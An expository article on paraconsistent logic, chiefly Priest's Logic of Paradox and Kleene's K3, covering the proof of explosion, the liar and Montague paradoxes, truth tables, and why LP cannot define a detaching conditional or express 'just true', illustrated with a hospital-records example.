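# Paraconsistent logic for self-referential reasoners: what LP and RM3 can and cannot express

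## What is explosion, and why would a self-referential reasoner meet a contradiction?

Paraconsistent logic studies reasoning from inconsistent premises. In classical logic, which textbooks teach and most mathematicians use, a contradiction entails every sentence. For example, from "it is raining" and "it is not raining" it follows that the moon is made of cheese. A logic is paraconsistent if this inference fails in it. Two of the simplest paraconsistent logics are the Logic of Paradox (LP), which the philosopher Graham Priest presented in 1979, and RM3, which has the same three truth values as LP and adds a stronger conditional. Both bear on an old problem with theories that can describe their own truth or assert that their own proofs are sound. Short, well-known arguments derive contradictions in such theories, and if their logic is classical, they then prove every sentence.

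### Consequence, consistency and triviality

A logic, here, is a formal language together with a relation of logical consequence, which determines which sentences follow from which others. Logicians define this relation either by rules of proof or by a condition on truth values, roughly that the conclusion must hold whenever the premises do. An inference is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A theory is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Logicians usually specify a theory by choosing axioms and taking all their consequences.

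A theory is inconsistent if it proves some sentence A and also its negation, not-A. It is trivial if it proves every sentence of its language. A trivial theory of arithmetic is useless because it proves 0 = 1 as well as 0 = 0. An inconsistent theory may still be useful, since it can prove some A and not-A without proving 0 = 1. Every trivial theory is inconsistent, but whether every inconsistent theory is trivial depends on the logic. Paraconsistent logicians therefore relax the classical tradition's basic requirement on theories from consistency to non-triviality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) explains.

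The two defects coincide in classical logic because of explosion, the principle that any sentence B follows from A and not-A. Explosion is also called *ex contradictione quodlibet* or *ex falso quodlibet*.

### The proof of explosion

Explosion takes very little to prove, although it looks like an arbitrary rule until one sees the proof. Let A and B be any two sentences.

1. A. (premise)
2. Not-A. (premise)
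3. A or B. (from line 1, by addition)
4. B. (from lines 2 and 3, by the disjunctive syllogism)

Addition is the rule that a disjunction holds if one of its parts holds, so "A or B" follows from A. The disjunctive syllogism derives B from "A or B" and not-A. For example, if the butler or the gardener did it, and the butler did not, then the gardener did. Both rules look reasonable, but B has no connection with A. It enters at line 3 only because addition allows any sentence as the other disjunct.

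Philosophers usually credit the proof to C. I. Lewis, the Harvard logician who founded modern modal logic. Mares and Paoli (2019), in *C.I. Lewis, E.J. Nelson, and the Modern Origins of Connexive Logic*, place it in *Symbolic Logic*, the book Lewis wrote with C. H. Langford in 1932. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* wrongly dates it to the 1950s.) Lewis offered the proof in defence of explosion. In a passage quoted in *A system of strict implication*, he and Langford said the "one serious doubt" about their account of deducibility was its result that an impossible proposition implies every proposition. Lewis could answer that doubt with the proof, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which line is wrong.

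Paraconsistent logicians mostly reject line 4, and the disjunctive syllogism it relies on is invalid in both LP and RM3. These logicians argue, roughly, that the detective's inference works because not-A rules out A, so if "A or B" holds, B must hold. But the proof assumes both A and not-A, so not-A has not ruled out A, and "A or B" may hold because of A alone, whether or not B holds. The rule is then reliable only where contradictions do not occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with Newtonian physics, which remains accurate for medium-sized things, and concludes that classical reasoning is still perfectly fine for sudoku puzzles and murder mysteries.

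A logic that gives up the disjunctive syllogism also loses detachment for the material conditional, the step from A and A ⊃ B to B. The conditional A ⊃ B is defined as "not-A or B", so this step is the disjunctive syllogism with a negation moved.

Explosion can also be derived without the disjunctive syllogism. Lewis's earlier argument, from 1918, doesn't use disjunction. It relies on antilogism, a principle Lewis took to be central to deductive reasoning: if X and Y together entail Z, then X and not-Z together entail not-Y. Mares and Paoli give a short version. "A and not-B" entails A, since a conjunction entails its parts. By antilogism, "A and not-A" then entails not-not-B, and so B, once the double negation cancels. So a paraconsistent logician who lets conjunctions entail their parts and double negations cancel must also reject antilogism. Explosion follows from several plausible sets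 of rules, and a paraconsistent logic must reject at least one rule in each.

### How explosion became orthodox

Explosion became the standard view towards the end of the nineteenth century, when Boole, Frege, Russell and others gave logic its mathematical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on paraconsistency, no one seems to have endorsed it in antiquity. Medieval logicians disagreed about it. Lenzen (2024), in *Even in Logic, Laws may Admit of Exceptions*, finds the "Lewis" proof fully stated in a work by Alexander Neckam from about 1180, and thinks it likely that William of Soissons had it earlier. Neckam's version ran from "Socrates is a human being and Socrates is not a human being" to "Socrates is a stone". Many medieval logicians held that anything follows from any impossibility, whether or not it has the form of a contradiction. But one twelfth-century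 school taught that nothing follows from an impossible proposition, and logicians at Cologne in the late fifteenth century rejected the disjunctive syllogism, much as paraconsistent logicians do now.

Logicians in Russia, Poland, South America, the United States and Australia developed formal alternatives during the twentieth century, mostly without knowing of one another's work. The word "paraconsistent" dates from 1976.

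### Why anyone would reject it

The most common argument against explosion is that people have used inconsistent theories without treating them as proving everything. The standard example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which require an accelerating charge to radiate, and an orbiting electron is accelerating. Physicists knew about this contradiction, but they kept using the theory to derive the spectrum of hydrogen and did not infer arbitrary claims from it. Historians tell a similar story about the early differential calculus, which treated infinitesimals as zero at one point in a calculation and as non-zero at another.

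This shows that competent scientists do not draw every conclusion that classical logic permits, and it would be strange to call that an oversight, but it does not show that they were reasoning in LP or any other particular system. Rival explanations keep classical logic. In one research programme, preservationism, the reasoner divides inconsistent premises into consistent subsets and argues classically within each. Bryson Brown and Priest have reconstructed the early calculus along related lines, as reasoning in separate consistent chunks with only some information allowed to pass between them.

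The philosopher Mark Colyvan illustrates the point with a joke proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the zeros of a certain function. The proof takes R to be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, derives that R both is and is not a member of itself, and concludes that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians would not accept this proof, but a classical mathematician can easily reject it without questioning explosion, because standard set theory recognises no such set as R. The joke is a problem only for someone who accepts both the contradiction and explosion.

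A hospital database that combines records from several sources will sooner or later hold conflicting entries about a patient, such as two different dates of birth. From that conflict, a computer that reasons classically can infer both that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that she is not. No general algorithm detects every inconsistency, so some conflicts will remain even after the data is cleaned. A non-explosive logic keeps these hidden conflicts from corrupting answers to unrelated questions. People can also hold inconsistent beliefs. An author who has checked every claim in her book believes each one, but like any sensible author, she also believes that the book contains at least one mistake. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet none of them seems unreasonable, and she is surely not committed to believing everything.

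In all these cases someone has made a mistake, or at least lacks information, and could in principle resolve the contradiction. Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model, and a clerk can telephone the patient. In the paradoxes of truth and of sets, however, the contradiction follows from principles that seem to be part of what "true" or "set" means, and further facts about the world would not remove it.

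### Paraconsistency and true contradictions

A logic is paraconsistent if, under its consequence relation, not everything follows from A and not-A. Dialetheism is the separate claim that some contradictions are true, and Priest is its best-known defender. Dialetheists hold that certain sentences, including the liar sentence, are both true and false; logicians call such sentences gluts. One can deny that everything follows from A and not-A while still thinking that the two are never true together, as the hospital's programmer presumably does.

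Dialetheists generally adopt a paraconsistent logic, because a dialetheist who kept explosion would have to accept every sentence as true, a view called trivialism that almost nobody finds intelligible. Paraconsistent logicians need not be dialetheists, and most are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) borrows a scale of commitment from Jc Beall and Greg Restall. The weakest position only rejects explosion. The next holds that some inconsistent, non-trivial theories are interesting or important, the next that some of them could be true, and the strongest that some of them are true.

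A reasoner that derives a contradiction about its own truth is a little hard to place on this scale. A database can store "A" and "not-A" as reports from two sources without treating either as true. But in a theory that proves both L and not-L, both have the same standing as its theorem that 2 + 2 = 4. One can study such a theory without believing it, but adopting it and taking its theorems to be true is much closer to dialetheism.

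### How a theory can refer to its own sentences

Kurt Gödel showed how a theory of numbers can contain sentences about sentences, by letting numbers stand for sentences. Each symbol of the language gets a code, for example 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". We then turn a string of symbols into one number by using the codes, in order, as exponents of successive primes. The sentence "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Since every number factorises into primes in only one way, anyone given 90 can recover the sentence. This coding turns facts about sentences into facts about numbers. We can check by calculation whether one string results from substituting a numeral into another, or whether a list of strings is a proof, and ordinary arithmetic can represent such calculations. The notation ⟨A⟩ stands for the numeral of A's code number and works like quotation marks in English.

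What turns this naming device into self-reference is a theorem called the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states it for any theory S that extends first-order arithmetic: for every formula P(x) there is a sentence D such that S proves

D if and only if P⟨D⟩.

So whatever property of sentences P expresses, some sentence D is provably equivalent to the claim that D has that property. To prove this, take a formula with one gap and put the formula's own code number into the gap. The result is a sentence with its own code number. Let d be the function that takes the first number to the second. The theory can express d because d can be calculated. Now let m be the code number of the formula P(d(x)), where x marks the gap, and let D be the sentence P(d(m)). By the definition of d, d(m) is the code number of the sentence we get by putting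 m into the gap of the formula numbered m, and that sentence is D. The theory can verify this calculation, so it proves that D holds if and only if P⟨D⟩ does.

Strictly speaking, D is a claim about numbers that only behaves like a sentence about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains a more direct method, which is to add to the language a name c for the very sentence in which c occurs. That sentence refers to itself without relying on an "if and only if", which is useful in logics with a weak conditional.

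Self-reference alone does not cause a contradiction. If P(x) expresses "x has fewer than a thousand symbols", the diagonal lemma yields a sentence that is plainly true or false. Contradictions can arise when P(x) involves truth, as in "x is not true".

### The liar

Suppose that the theory's language has a predicate T for truth. The obvious principle to govern it is the T-schema, which the Polish logician Alfred Tarski made the test of any adequate account of truth: for every sentence A,

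T⟨A⟩ if and only if A.

According to the T-schema, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. If the schema's conditional supports detachment, two rules of inference follow. Release takes T⟨A⟩, which means that A is true, to A, and capture takes A to T⟨A⟩.

Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "x is not true" yields a liar sentence, L, which is equivalent to not-T⟨L⟩. The derivation follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the liar.

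1. T⟨L⟩ or not-T⟨L⟩. (excluded middle, the law that every sentence or its negation holds)
2. Suppose T⟨L⟩. By release, L. But L is equivalent to not-T⟨L⟩, so not-T⟨L⟩. On this supposition, then, T⟨L⟩ and not-T⟨L⟩.
3. Suppose instead not-T⟨L⟩. That is equivalent to L, so L. By capture, T⟨L⟩. On this supposition too, T⟨L⟩ and not-T⟨L⟩.
4. T⟨L⟩ and not-T⟨L⟩. (from lines 1 to 3, since both cases lead to it)
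5. B. (from line 4, by explosion)

B can be any sentence. The argument up to line 4 is essentially Tarski's theorem that any theory extending first-order arithmetic and containing the T-schema is inconsistent. Line 5 makes any such classical theory trivial.

Tarski concluded that a language of this kind cannot contain its own truth predicate, and that truth for one language has to be defined in a richer one. This is consistent and most mathematicians are content with it, but it means the theory cannot describe its own truth, which was the original goal. Rejecting excluded middle at line 1, and holding that L is neither true nor untrue, is not enough by itself to avoid the contradiction. Suppose T⟨L⟩. Then not-T⟨L⟩ follows, as in line 2, so the supposition refutes itself and we can conclude not-T⟨L⟩ without using excluded middle. The contradiction then follows by line 3. Anyone who takes this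 approach must therefore restrict the rules for negation further.

The paraconsistent response accepts lines 1 to 4 and rejects line 5. The theory keeps its truth predicate, the T-schema and the contradiction, but the contradiction no longer implies every sentence. This may not be enough, because Curry's paradox uses a self-referential conditional to derive an arbitrary B without first deriving a contradiction.

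### Reasoners that refer to their own proofs

Here, a self-referential reasoner is one whose theory contains a predicate for its own truth or its own proofs. It need not be conscious, a person or a machine, but some of the sentences it can prove or refute must be about what it proves or which of its sentences are true.

A theory of arithmetic can use the coding to define its own provability predicate, Prov, without contradiction as far as anyone knows, but a contradiction arises once the reasoner also trusts its proofs. Richard Montague showed this in 1963 for a predicate K, "is knowable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on self-reference sets out the argument. Montague assumed that whatever is knowable is true, that this principle is itself knowable, that the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, and that whatever follows from knowable things by detachment is knowable.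 The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N equivalent to not-K⟨N⟩. Suppose K⟨N⟩. Then N is true, because whatever is knowable is true, and so not-K⟨N⟩. Since K⟨N⟩ implies its own negation, not-K⟨N⟩ must hold, and therefore so must N. But every step of this proof used only things that are knowable, so N is knowable too, which gives K⟨N⟩ and contradicts not-K⟨N⟩.

These assumptions are weaker than the T-schema because they don't imply that every truth is knowable. K can also be read as "provable in this very theory". The assumption that whatever is knowable is true then becomes the reflection schema: for every sentence A, if Prov⟨A⟩ then A. If the theory proves every instance of that schema, the remaining assumptions hold automatically for the usual provability predicate, and the contradiction follows. A consistent classical theory of arithmetic therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that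 the sentence is true if the theory proves it. Löb's theorem gives the exact limit, and an agent faces the same limit when it has to decide whether to approve a successor that reasons as it does.

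## How does the Logic of Paradox keep a contradiction from spreading?

In the Logic of Paradox (LP), a sentence can be both true and false. If A is such a sentence, then A and not-A both hold, while an unrelated sentence B may be only false, so B does not follow from the contradiction. The words "not", "and" and "or" keep their classical meanings, but allowing sentences to be both true and false also invalidates several common inferences, including modus ponens for the material conditional.

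Florencio Asenjo proposed the three-valued approach in his 1954 doctoral dissertation. In 1966 he published the logic as a "calculus of antinomies". An antinomy is a sentence that, like the liar, seems to be both true and false. Priest (1979) gave the logic its present name in *The logic of paradox*. According to *Glutty theories and the logic of antinomies* (Beall, Hughes and Vandegrift, 2013), Priest also extended it to sentences with "all" and "some".

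### The values and the tables

Every sentence has one of three values: t (only true), b (both true and false) or f (only false). The connectives follow the classical rules, with truth and falsity worked out separately. Not-A is true if A is false, and false if A is true. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

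LP needs all of these rules, but half would be redundant in classical logic, where a sentence is false exactly when it is not true. Suppose A has the value b and B has the value f. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and also false because both parts are false, so its value is b. "A and B" is false and not true, so its value is f. The other cases work the same way, and A ⊃ B is again short for "not-A or B".

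| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

The table is easier to remember if we order the values f, b, t. A conjunction has the lower value of its two parts and a disjunction the higher, while negation swaps t with f and leaves b alone. "Everything is red" has the lowest value among its instances, and "something is red" the highest. In the version of LP with such sentences, each predicate has an extension, the things it is true of, and an antiextension, the things it is false of. Every object must belong to at least one and may belong to both.

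The values t and b are designated, because a sentence with either value is at least true. An inference is valid in LP if no assignment of values makes all its premises designated and its conclusion f. A sentence is valid, or a tautology, if no assignment gives it the value f.

### The step that fails in Lewis's proof

One assignment is enough to show that explosion is invalid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one in which A is b and B is f. Under this assignment, Lewis's proof runs as follows.

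1. A has the value b.
2. Not-A has the value b.
3. "A or B" has the value b.
4. B has the value f.

The first three lines are designated and the last is not. The argument therefore fails at line 4, which uses the disjunctive syllogism, and not at line 3, which uses addition. The same assignment refutes antilogism, the principle behind Lewis's earlier argument. "A and not-B" entails A in LP, but "A and not-A" does not entail not-not-B, which here has the value f.

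### What survives and what fails

Most of the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" are valid in LP. Greati, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Generating proof systems for three-valued propositional logics*, list fifteen such rules which, together with excluded middle, yield every valid inference of the logic. They include adjunction (from the premises A and B to "A and B"), simplification (from "A and B" to A) and addition (from A to "A or B"). Double negations cancel, and De Morgan's laws hold, so not-(A and B) is equivalent to "not-A or not-B", and not-(A or B) to "not-A and not-B". Reasoning by cases is also valid, so if C follows from A alone and from B alone, it follows from "A or B".

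Some paraconsistent logics give up adjunction. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski designed his discussive logic for debates in which one speaker asserts A and another asserts not-A. In that logic, the two assertions do not combine into "A and not-A". An LP reasoner can combine them and state the contradiction in a single sentence.

The material conditional keeps some of its classical properties. Contraction, the rule that takes A ⊃ (A ⊃ B) to A ⊃ B, is valid because the premise is equivalent to "not-A or not-A or B", and repeating a disjunct doesn't change the value. Contraposition is valid too, since A ⊃ B and not-B ⊃ not-A always have the same value.

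The following classical rules fail. Under the assignments shown, every premise has the value b and the conclusion has the value f.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A; not-A | B | A = b, B = f |
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not-A | B | A = b, B = f |
| Modus ponens | A; A ⊃ B | B | A = b, B = f |
| Modus tollens | A ⊃ B; not-B | not-A | A = t, B = b |
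| Transitivity of ⊃ | A ⊃ B; B ⊃ C | A ⊃ C | A = t, B = b, C = f |
| Reductio | A ⊃ (B and not-B) | not-A | A = t, B = b |

*Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025) mentions the well-known failures of modus ponens and modus tollens. The counterexamples to transitivity and reductio are simple calculations from the truth tables. In the counterexample to transitivity, B is a glut, which means it is both true and false. A ⊃ B holds only because B is true, and B ⊃ C holds only because B is false, so both conditionals hold without any connection between A and C.

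The usual way to refute an assumption is reductio, which shows that it leads to a contradiction. In LP, an assumption that implies a contradiction about something else cannot in general be rejected this way, because the contradiction may hold. But an LP reasoner can still reject an assumption that materially implies its own negation, because A ⊃ not-A is just "not-A or not-A", from which not-A follows. Montague takes a step of this kind in his argument about knowability, where he infers not-K⟨N⟩ from the fact that K⟨N⟩ implies not-K⟨N⟩.

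LP therefore also blocks some inferences from consistent premises, such as material modus ponens, the inference from A and A ⊃ B to B. In 1984, Solomon Feferman concluded about LP and its close relative K3 that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on in either logic". Hazen and Pelletier (2017) quote this verdict in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M* before they look for better conditionals to add. In *Free of Detachment*, Beall (2013) says the loss of material modus ponens is the basis of a longstanding and very common objection to the view that some sentences are both true and false, and tries to answer that objection.

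### Why LP has all the classical tautologies

LP has fewer valid inferences than classical logic but exactly the same tautologies. Greati and colleagues cite Priest's 1979 paper for this theorem, while Petrukhin (2026), in *On Three-Valued Dependence-Like Logics*, credits it to a 1975 paper by J. M. Martin. The proof here follows one by Richard Epstein that Petrukhin adapts.

Every tautology of LP is also a classical tautology. The LP tables agree with the classical ones wherever the parts are t or f, so any classical assignment that makes a sentence false also gives it the value f in LP.

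For the other half, suppose that some LP assignment gives a sentence the value f. Change every b among its simplest parts, those without connectives, to t. Any compound sentence that was t or f before the change keeps its value. For example, a disjunction is t only if one of its parts is t, and f only if both parts are f, and in either case those parts keep their values. The same holds for negation and conjunction. So our sentence is still f, but all its simplest parts are now t or f, which makes the assignment classical. Any sentence that can be f in LP can therefore be false classically, so no classical tautology can be f in LP.

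The argument does not extend to inferences, because a counterexample to an inference must also make the premises designated, and changing b to t can make a premise undesignated. In the counterexample to explosion, changing A from b to t leaves B as f but changes not-A from b to f, so the premise not-A is no longer designated.

### Valid sentences and valid rules

Since LP has all the classical tautologies, these two sentences are among them:

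(A and not-A) ⊃ B

(A and (A ⊃ B)) ⊃ B

They look like statements of explosion and modus ponens, and both rules are invalid in LP. If A is b and B is f, each sentence has the value b, because its antecedent is b and a conditional with the antecedent b is always at least true. (Hazen and Pelletier write that the second sentence is "always T", but by their own table it has the value B here. It is always designated, which is what its validity requires.)

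In LP's truth tables, a conditional X ⊃ Y has the value f only when X is t and Y is f. So if X ⊃ Y is a tautology, Y is at least true whenever X is *just true*, but Y may be f when X is a glut. The inference from X to Y is valid only if Y is at least true in both cases. "A and not-A" is never just true, so "(A and not-A) ⊃ B" is a tautology whatever B is. The rule of explosion, which infers B from "A and not-A", still fails because "A and not-A" can be a glut while B is f.

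In LP, therefore, A ⊃ B is a tautology whenever B follows from A, but it can also be a tautology when B doesn't follow from A. This is probably why logicians seem to disagree about the deduction theorem, which links inferences to conditionals. Hazen and Pelletier say that it holds for LP, while Greati and colleagues say that the material conditional does not satisfy it. Hazen and Pelletier seem to mean only the step from a valid inference to a valid conditional, but Greati and colleagues also require the converse.

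We cannot add modus ponens to LP without letting contradictions spread. Given A and not-A, adjunction yields "A and not-A", and modus ponens with the tautology (A and not-A) ⊃ B then yields B, for any B. Greati and colleagues note that adding the rule turns LP back into classical logic.

LP also keeps the classical tautology not-(A and not-A), the law of non-contradiction. If A is a glut, "A and not-A" and its negation both have the value b. A theory in LP can therefore contain the negation of every contradiction and still contain some contradictions.

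### A small set of beliefs with one contradiction

Take again the hospital computer with two dates of birth for one patient. Let O be "she was born before 1960", V "she is due a shingles vaccine", H "she has a fever", C "she needs a blood test" and P "she is allergic to penicillin". The computer holds five beliefs:

O, not-O, O ⊃ V, H, H ⊃ C.

There is only one contradiction here, and it concerns her date of birth. Two LP assignments show what an LP reasoner may not infer.

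| Sentence | Only O is a glut | O and H are gluts |
|---|---|---|
| O | b | b |
| not-O | b | b |
| O ⊃ V | b | b |
| H | t | b |
| H ⊃ C | t | b |
| V | f | f |
| C | t | f |
| P | f | f |

All five beliefs are designated under both assignments, but P is f, so the conflict over her birthday implies nothing about penicillin. V does not follow either. That seems right, since the only reason to think she is due the vaccine is a claim whose negation is also in the records.

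The LP reasoner cannot conclude C, that she needs a blood test, even though no record contradicts her having a fever and she needs the test if she has one. C is true when O is the only glut, but a valid conclusion must hold under every assignment that makes the beliefs designated. One of those assignments makes H a glut as well and C false. LP allows this assignment because a sentence can be a glut even if no one has contradicted it.

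The reasoner can still draw many conclusions, including "O and H", "H or P" and "O and not-O". "C or (H and not-H)" also follows, which means that either the patient needs a blood test or the claim that she has a fever is a glut. A doctor who knows that the fever is an ordinary fact will read this as a recommendation to test her blood. But getting from the disjunction to C would require the disjunctive syllogism, which is invalid in LP, and adding the belief not-(H and not-H) doesn't help. Any remedy has to find another way to represent that H is not a glut.

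The corresponding conclusion about the vaccine, "V or (O and not-O)", also follows, but it is useless. The reasoner already accepts "O and not-O", so the disjunction holds whether or not she is due the vaccine.

### The same tables with only t designated

The American logician Stephen Kleene used the same tables for "not", "and" and "or" differently. In his logic K3, the third value means that a sentence is neither true nor false, or that its value is undefined. Kleene was interested in computations that may never finish. If a program has found that q is true, it can report that "p or q" is true even while it is still calculating p. A sentence with the third value is not yet established, so K3 designates only t.

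This change reverses most of the results above. Explosion is valid in K3 because A and not-A can never both be t, so no assignment makes both premises designated. Modus ponens and the disjunctive syllogism are valid too. But K3 has no tautologies. If every simple sentence has the third value, so does every compound one, and that value is not designated, so even A ⊃ A and "A or not-A" fail.

*A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) describes versions of LP and K3 with an added conditional as duals, and traces all their differences to whether the third value is read as "both" or "neither". Without the added conditional, the truth tables show that A entails B in LP if and only if not-B entails not-A in K3. The LP entailment requires A to be f whenever B is f. The K3 entailment requires not-A to be t whenever not-B is t, which is the same condition because negation swaps t and f.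 This correspondence pairs excluded middle, which holds in LP but not in K3, with explosion, which holds in K3 but not in LP.

A reasoner that has already proved both L and not-L needs LP, because in K3 the two together entail every sentence. K3 can help only a reasoner that avoids proving both.

### What does it mean to be both true and false?

The tables specify how gluts behave but not what a glut is. Dialetheists hold that a glut really is both true and false. Beall and colleagues distinguish several ways to arrive at this view. One may think that certain predicates, such as "is true", are unavoidably inconsistent because of what they mean, or that a predicate becomes inconsistent only in certain circumstances. Beall and colleagues illustrate the second view with an example from Priest, in which the law gives every citizen the right to vote and denies it to every felon. A contradiction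 arises only if a citizen commits a felony, because that citizen then both has and lacks the right to vote. Anyone who thinks that one rule must override the other will not count this as a glut. One may also believe that our best theory of the world will be inconsistent without knowing which predicates are responsible.

In 1975 Asenjo and J. Tamburino presented a logic that sorts predicates in advance into those that cannot produce gluts and those that must. LP makes no such division, so any predicate may be inconsistent. Beall and colleagues point out that LP allows an object of which every predicate is both true and false. In the hospital example, then, LP cannot mark "has a fever" as a predicate that cannot produce gluts.

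The other reading, which goes back to the logician Nuel Belnap, takes the values to record what someone has told a computer, or what a reasoner is committed to, so it does not require true contradictions. A sentence is b if some source has asserted it and some source has denied it, though in reality it may be just true or just false. This reading suits the hospital's records, but LP is not quite the right logic for them because it has no value for a question that no source has answered, and most databases leave most questions unanswered. Belnap's own system has a fourth value, "neither", for this case. An LP reasoner must accept "P or not-P" even when it has no information about penicillin, which makes sense if the sentence is about the patient but less sense if it reports what the sources have said.

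The LessWrong post *Logic of paradox a too simple paraconsistent logic* calls the third value "undetermined", but that word suits K3 better. LP treats sentences with the value b as holding, and we have no reason to treat an unsettled sentence that way.

### Would a different table for "if" help?

The trouble lies largely in the conditional, so one natural step is to try a different one. Petrukhin (2026) studies a variant of LP that keeps the tables for "not", "and" and "or" but replaces ⊃ with a conditional that has the value b whenever either of its parts does. He wants to connect three-valued logic with logics in which the two parts of a conditional must share a subject matter, and does not offer the new conditional as a way to restore modus ponens.

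Petrukhin's conditional differs from ⊃ in two rows of the table. When A is b and B is t, or when A is f and B is b, ⊃ has the value t and Petrukhin's conditional has b. Both values are designated, so the two conditionals hold under the same assignments, and the difference matters only when they are part of a larger sentence. In LP, not-(A ⊃ B) entails not-(not-A or B) because the two are the same sentence, but the corresponding inference fails for Petrukhin's conditional. The tautologies are still the classical ones, and modus ponens still fails because the conditional is b when A is b and B is f.

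A conditional that supports modus ponens must have the value f in that row. No connective defined from "not", "and" and "or" can have f there and also make "if A then A" valid. Petrukhin's conditional can be defined from these three in LP, as "(not-A or B) and (A or not-A) and (B or not-B)".

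## What can LP not express?

LP lacks a usable conditional. It also has no formula that holds when A is only true and fails when A is a glut, and asserting not-A in LP does not rule out A. All three limits follow from how the connectives treat the value b.

### The information order

The order f, b, t ranks the values from least to most true. We can also rank them by information. Since b means both true and false, it includes the information in both t and f, so both rank below b. Neither t nor f ranks below the other.

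Suppose that part of a compound sentence changes from t to b. The part is still true but is now also false. LP's rules make a compound true or false because certain parts are true or false, never because a part *fails* to be true or false. Adding a value to a part can therefore add a value to the compound but cannot remove one, so the compound either keeps its value or becomes b. Logicians call a connective with this property monotone. Formulas built from monotone connectives are also monotone, so everything LP can define is monotone.

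Da Ré, Szmuc and colleagues (2023), in *On three-valued presentations of classical logic*, describe what monotone connectives look like in a grid. If the rows and columns run in the order t, b, f, no t is directly beside, above or below an f. The material conditional passes this test:

| A ⊃ B | B = t | B = b | B = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = t | t | b | f |
| A = b | t | b | b |
| A = f | t | t | t |

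Da Ré and colleagues put the third value at the bottom of the information order, which fits Kleene's reading of it as "neither". Reversing the order does not change which connectives are monotone.

If every atom (a simple sentence without connectives) has the value b, then every formula has the value b, because LP's tables for "not", "and" and "or" all give b when their inputs are b. Hazen and Pelletier point out that LP therefore cannot express every truth table, since no formula can turn inputs that are all b into t or f. This assignment also makes every formula of LP designated, so any beliefs we add to the hospital computer are compatible with every sentence in its records being a glut.

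*Truth Set Algebra* (2022) uses the same feature, with the third value read as "unknown", to show that "not", "and" and "or" cannot define the conditional of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which is t when both its parts have the third value. The paper also states that the conditional remains undefinable if we add constants, sentences whose values never change. The all-b argument no longer applies, because a constant with the value t stays t whatever the atoms are, but monotonicity still proves the result. Łukasiewicz's conditional is f when its parts are t and f, and raising both parts to b would turn it into t, which monotonicity rules out.

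### Why no useful conditional detaches

Beall, Forster and Seligman (2013) proved in *A Note on Freedom from Detachment in the Logic of Paradox* that LP cannot define a two-place connective that supports detachment, except trivially. A connective ⊙ supports detachment if every assignment that makes A and A ⊙ B designated also makes B designated. "A and B" does this trivially, since it entails B on its own.

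Beall, Forster and Seligman derive their theorem from a more general result about variable sharing, meaning the atoms that formulas have in common. We can derive one such result from the truth tables. In LP, if A and C together entail B, and A shares no atoms with B, then C alone entails B.

To see why, suppose that C does not entail B. Then some assignment gives C a designated value and B the value f. If we change the value of every atom in A to b, A also has the value b. C is still designated, because changing atoms to b either leaves its value alone or changes it to b. B is still f, because it contains none of the atoms we changed. So A and C together do not entail B either.

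Take two different atoms, p and q, and suppose that p and p ⊙ q entail q. Since p shares no atoms with q, p ⊙ q must entail q by itself. The same reasoning gives another proof that explosion fails. The premises p and not-p share no atoms with q, so if they entailed q, q would follow from no premises.

A shorter argument uses only the table for ⊙. Detachment requires A ⊙ B to be f when A is b and B is f, because A is then designated and B is not. Changing A from b to t or f, with B fixed, lowers A in the information order, so by monotonicity A ⊙ B must stay the same or move lower. Nothing is below f, so A ⊙ B stays f. A ⊙ B is therefore f whenever B is f, which means that B is designated whenever A ⊙ B is.

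Such a connective is a poor conditional. If A is f, then "if A then A" is f as well. If a computer used ⊙ to record the rule "if the patient has a fever, she needs a blood test", the rule alone would imply that she needs the blood test, even if she has no fever. A conditional that supports detachment and also validates "if A then A" has to be non-monotone, so we cannot define it in LP and would have to add it as a new connective.

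### "Just true"

The LP reasoner can conclude that the hospital patient needs a blood test only if it has a belief that rules out a glut about her fever. Expressing that belief requires a formula that is designated when A is t and has the value f when A is b.

In LP, a formula whose only atom is A must be b when A is b. When A is t or f, the formula must also be t or f. This leaves four possible tables, and LP has a formula for each. The last two rows show what we would need.

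| | A = t | A = b | A = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | b | f |
| not-A | f | b | t |
| A or not-A | t | b | t |
| A and not-A | f | b | f |
| *Needed for "A is just true"* | t | f | f |
| *Needed for "A is consistent"* | t | f | t |

Bringing in other atoms does not help, because they too may all be b.

The obvious formula for saying that A holds without being contradictory, "A and not-(A and not-A)", fails in LP because it has the same truth table as A. When A is t the formula is t, and when A is f it is f. When A is b the formula is b, like every formula whose atoms are all b, and is therefore designated.

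A truth predicate does not help either if T⟨A⟩ always has the same value as A. "A is true and not-A is not true" then has the same value as "A and not-not-A", which is again the value of A. A dialetheist can therefore say that the liar sentence is true and not false, and by these tables the claim holds, although its negation holds as well. (Monotonicity, which causes this trouble, is also what makes it possible to add such a truth predicate without triviality.)

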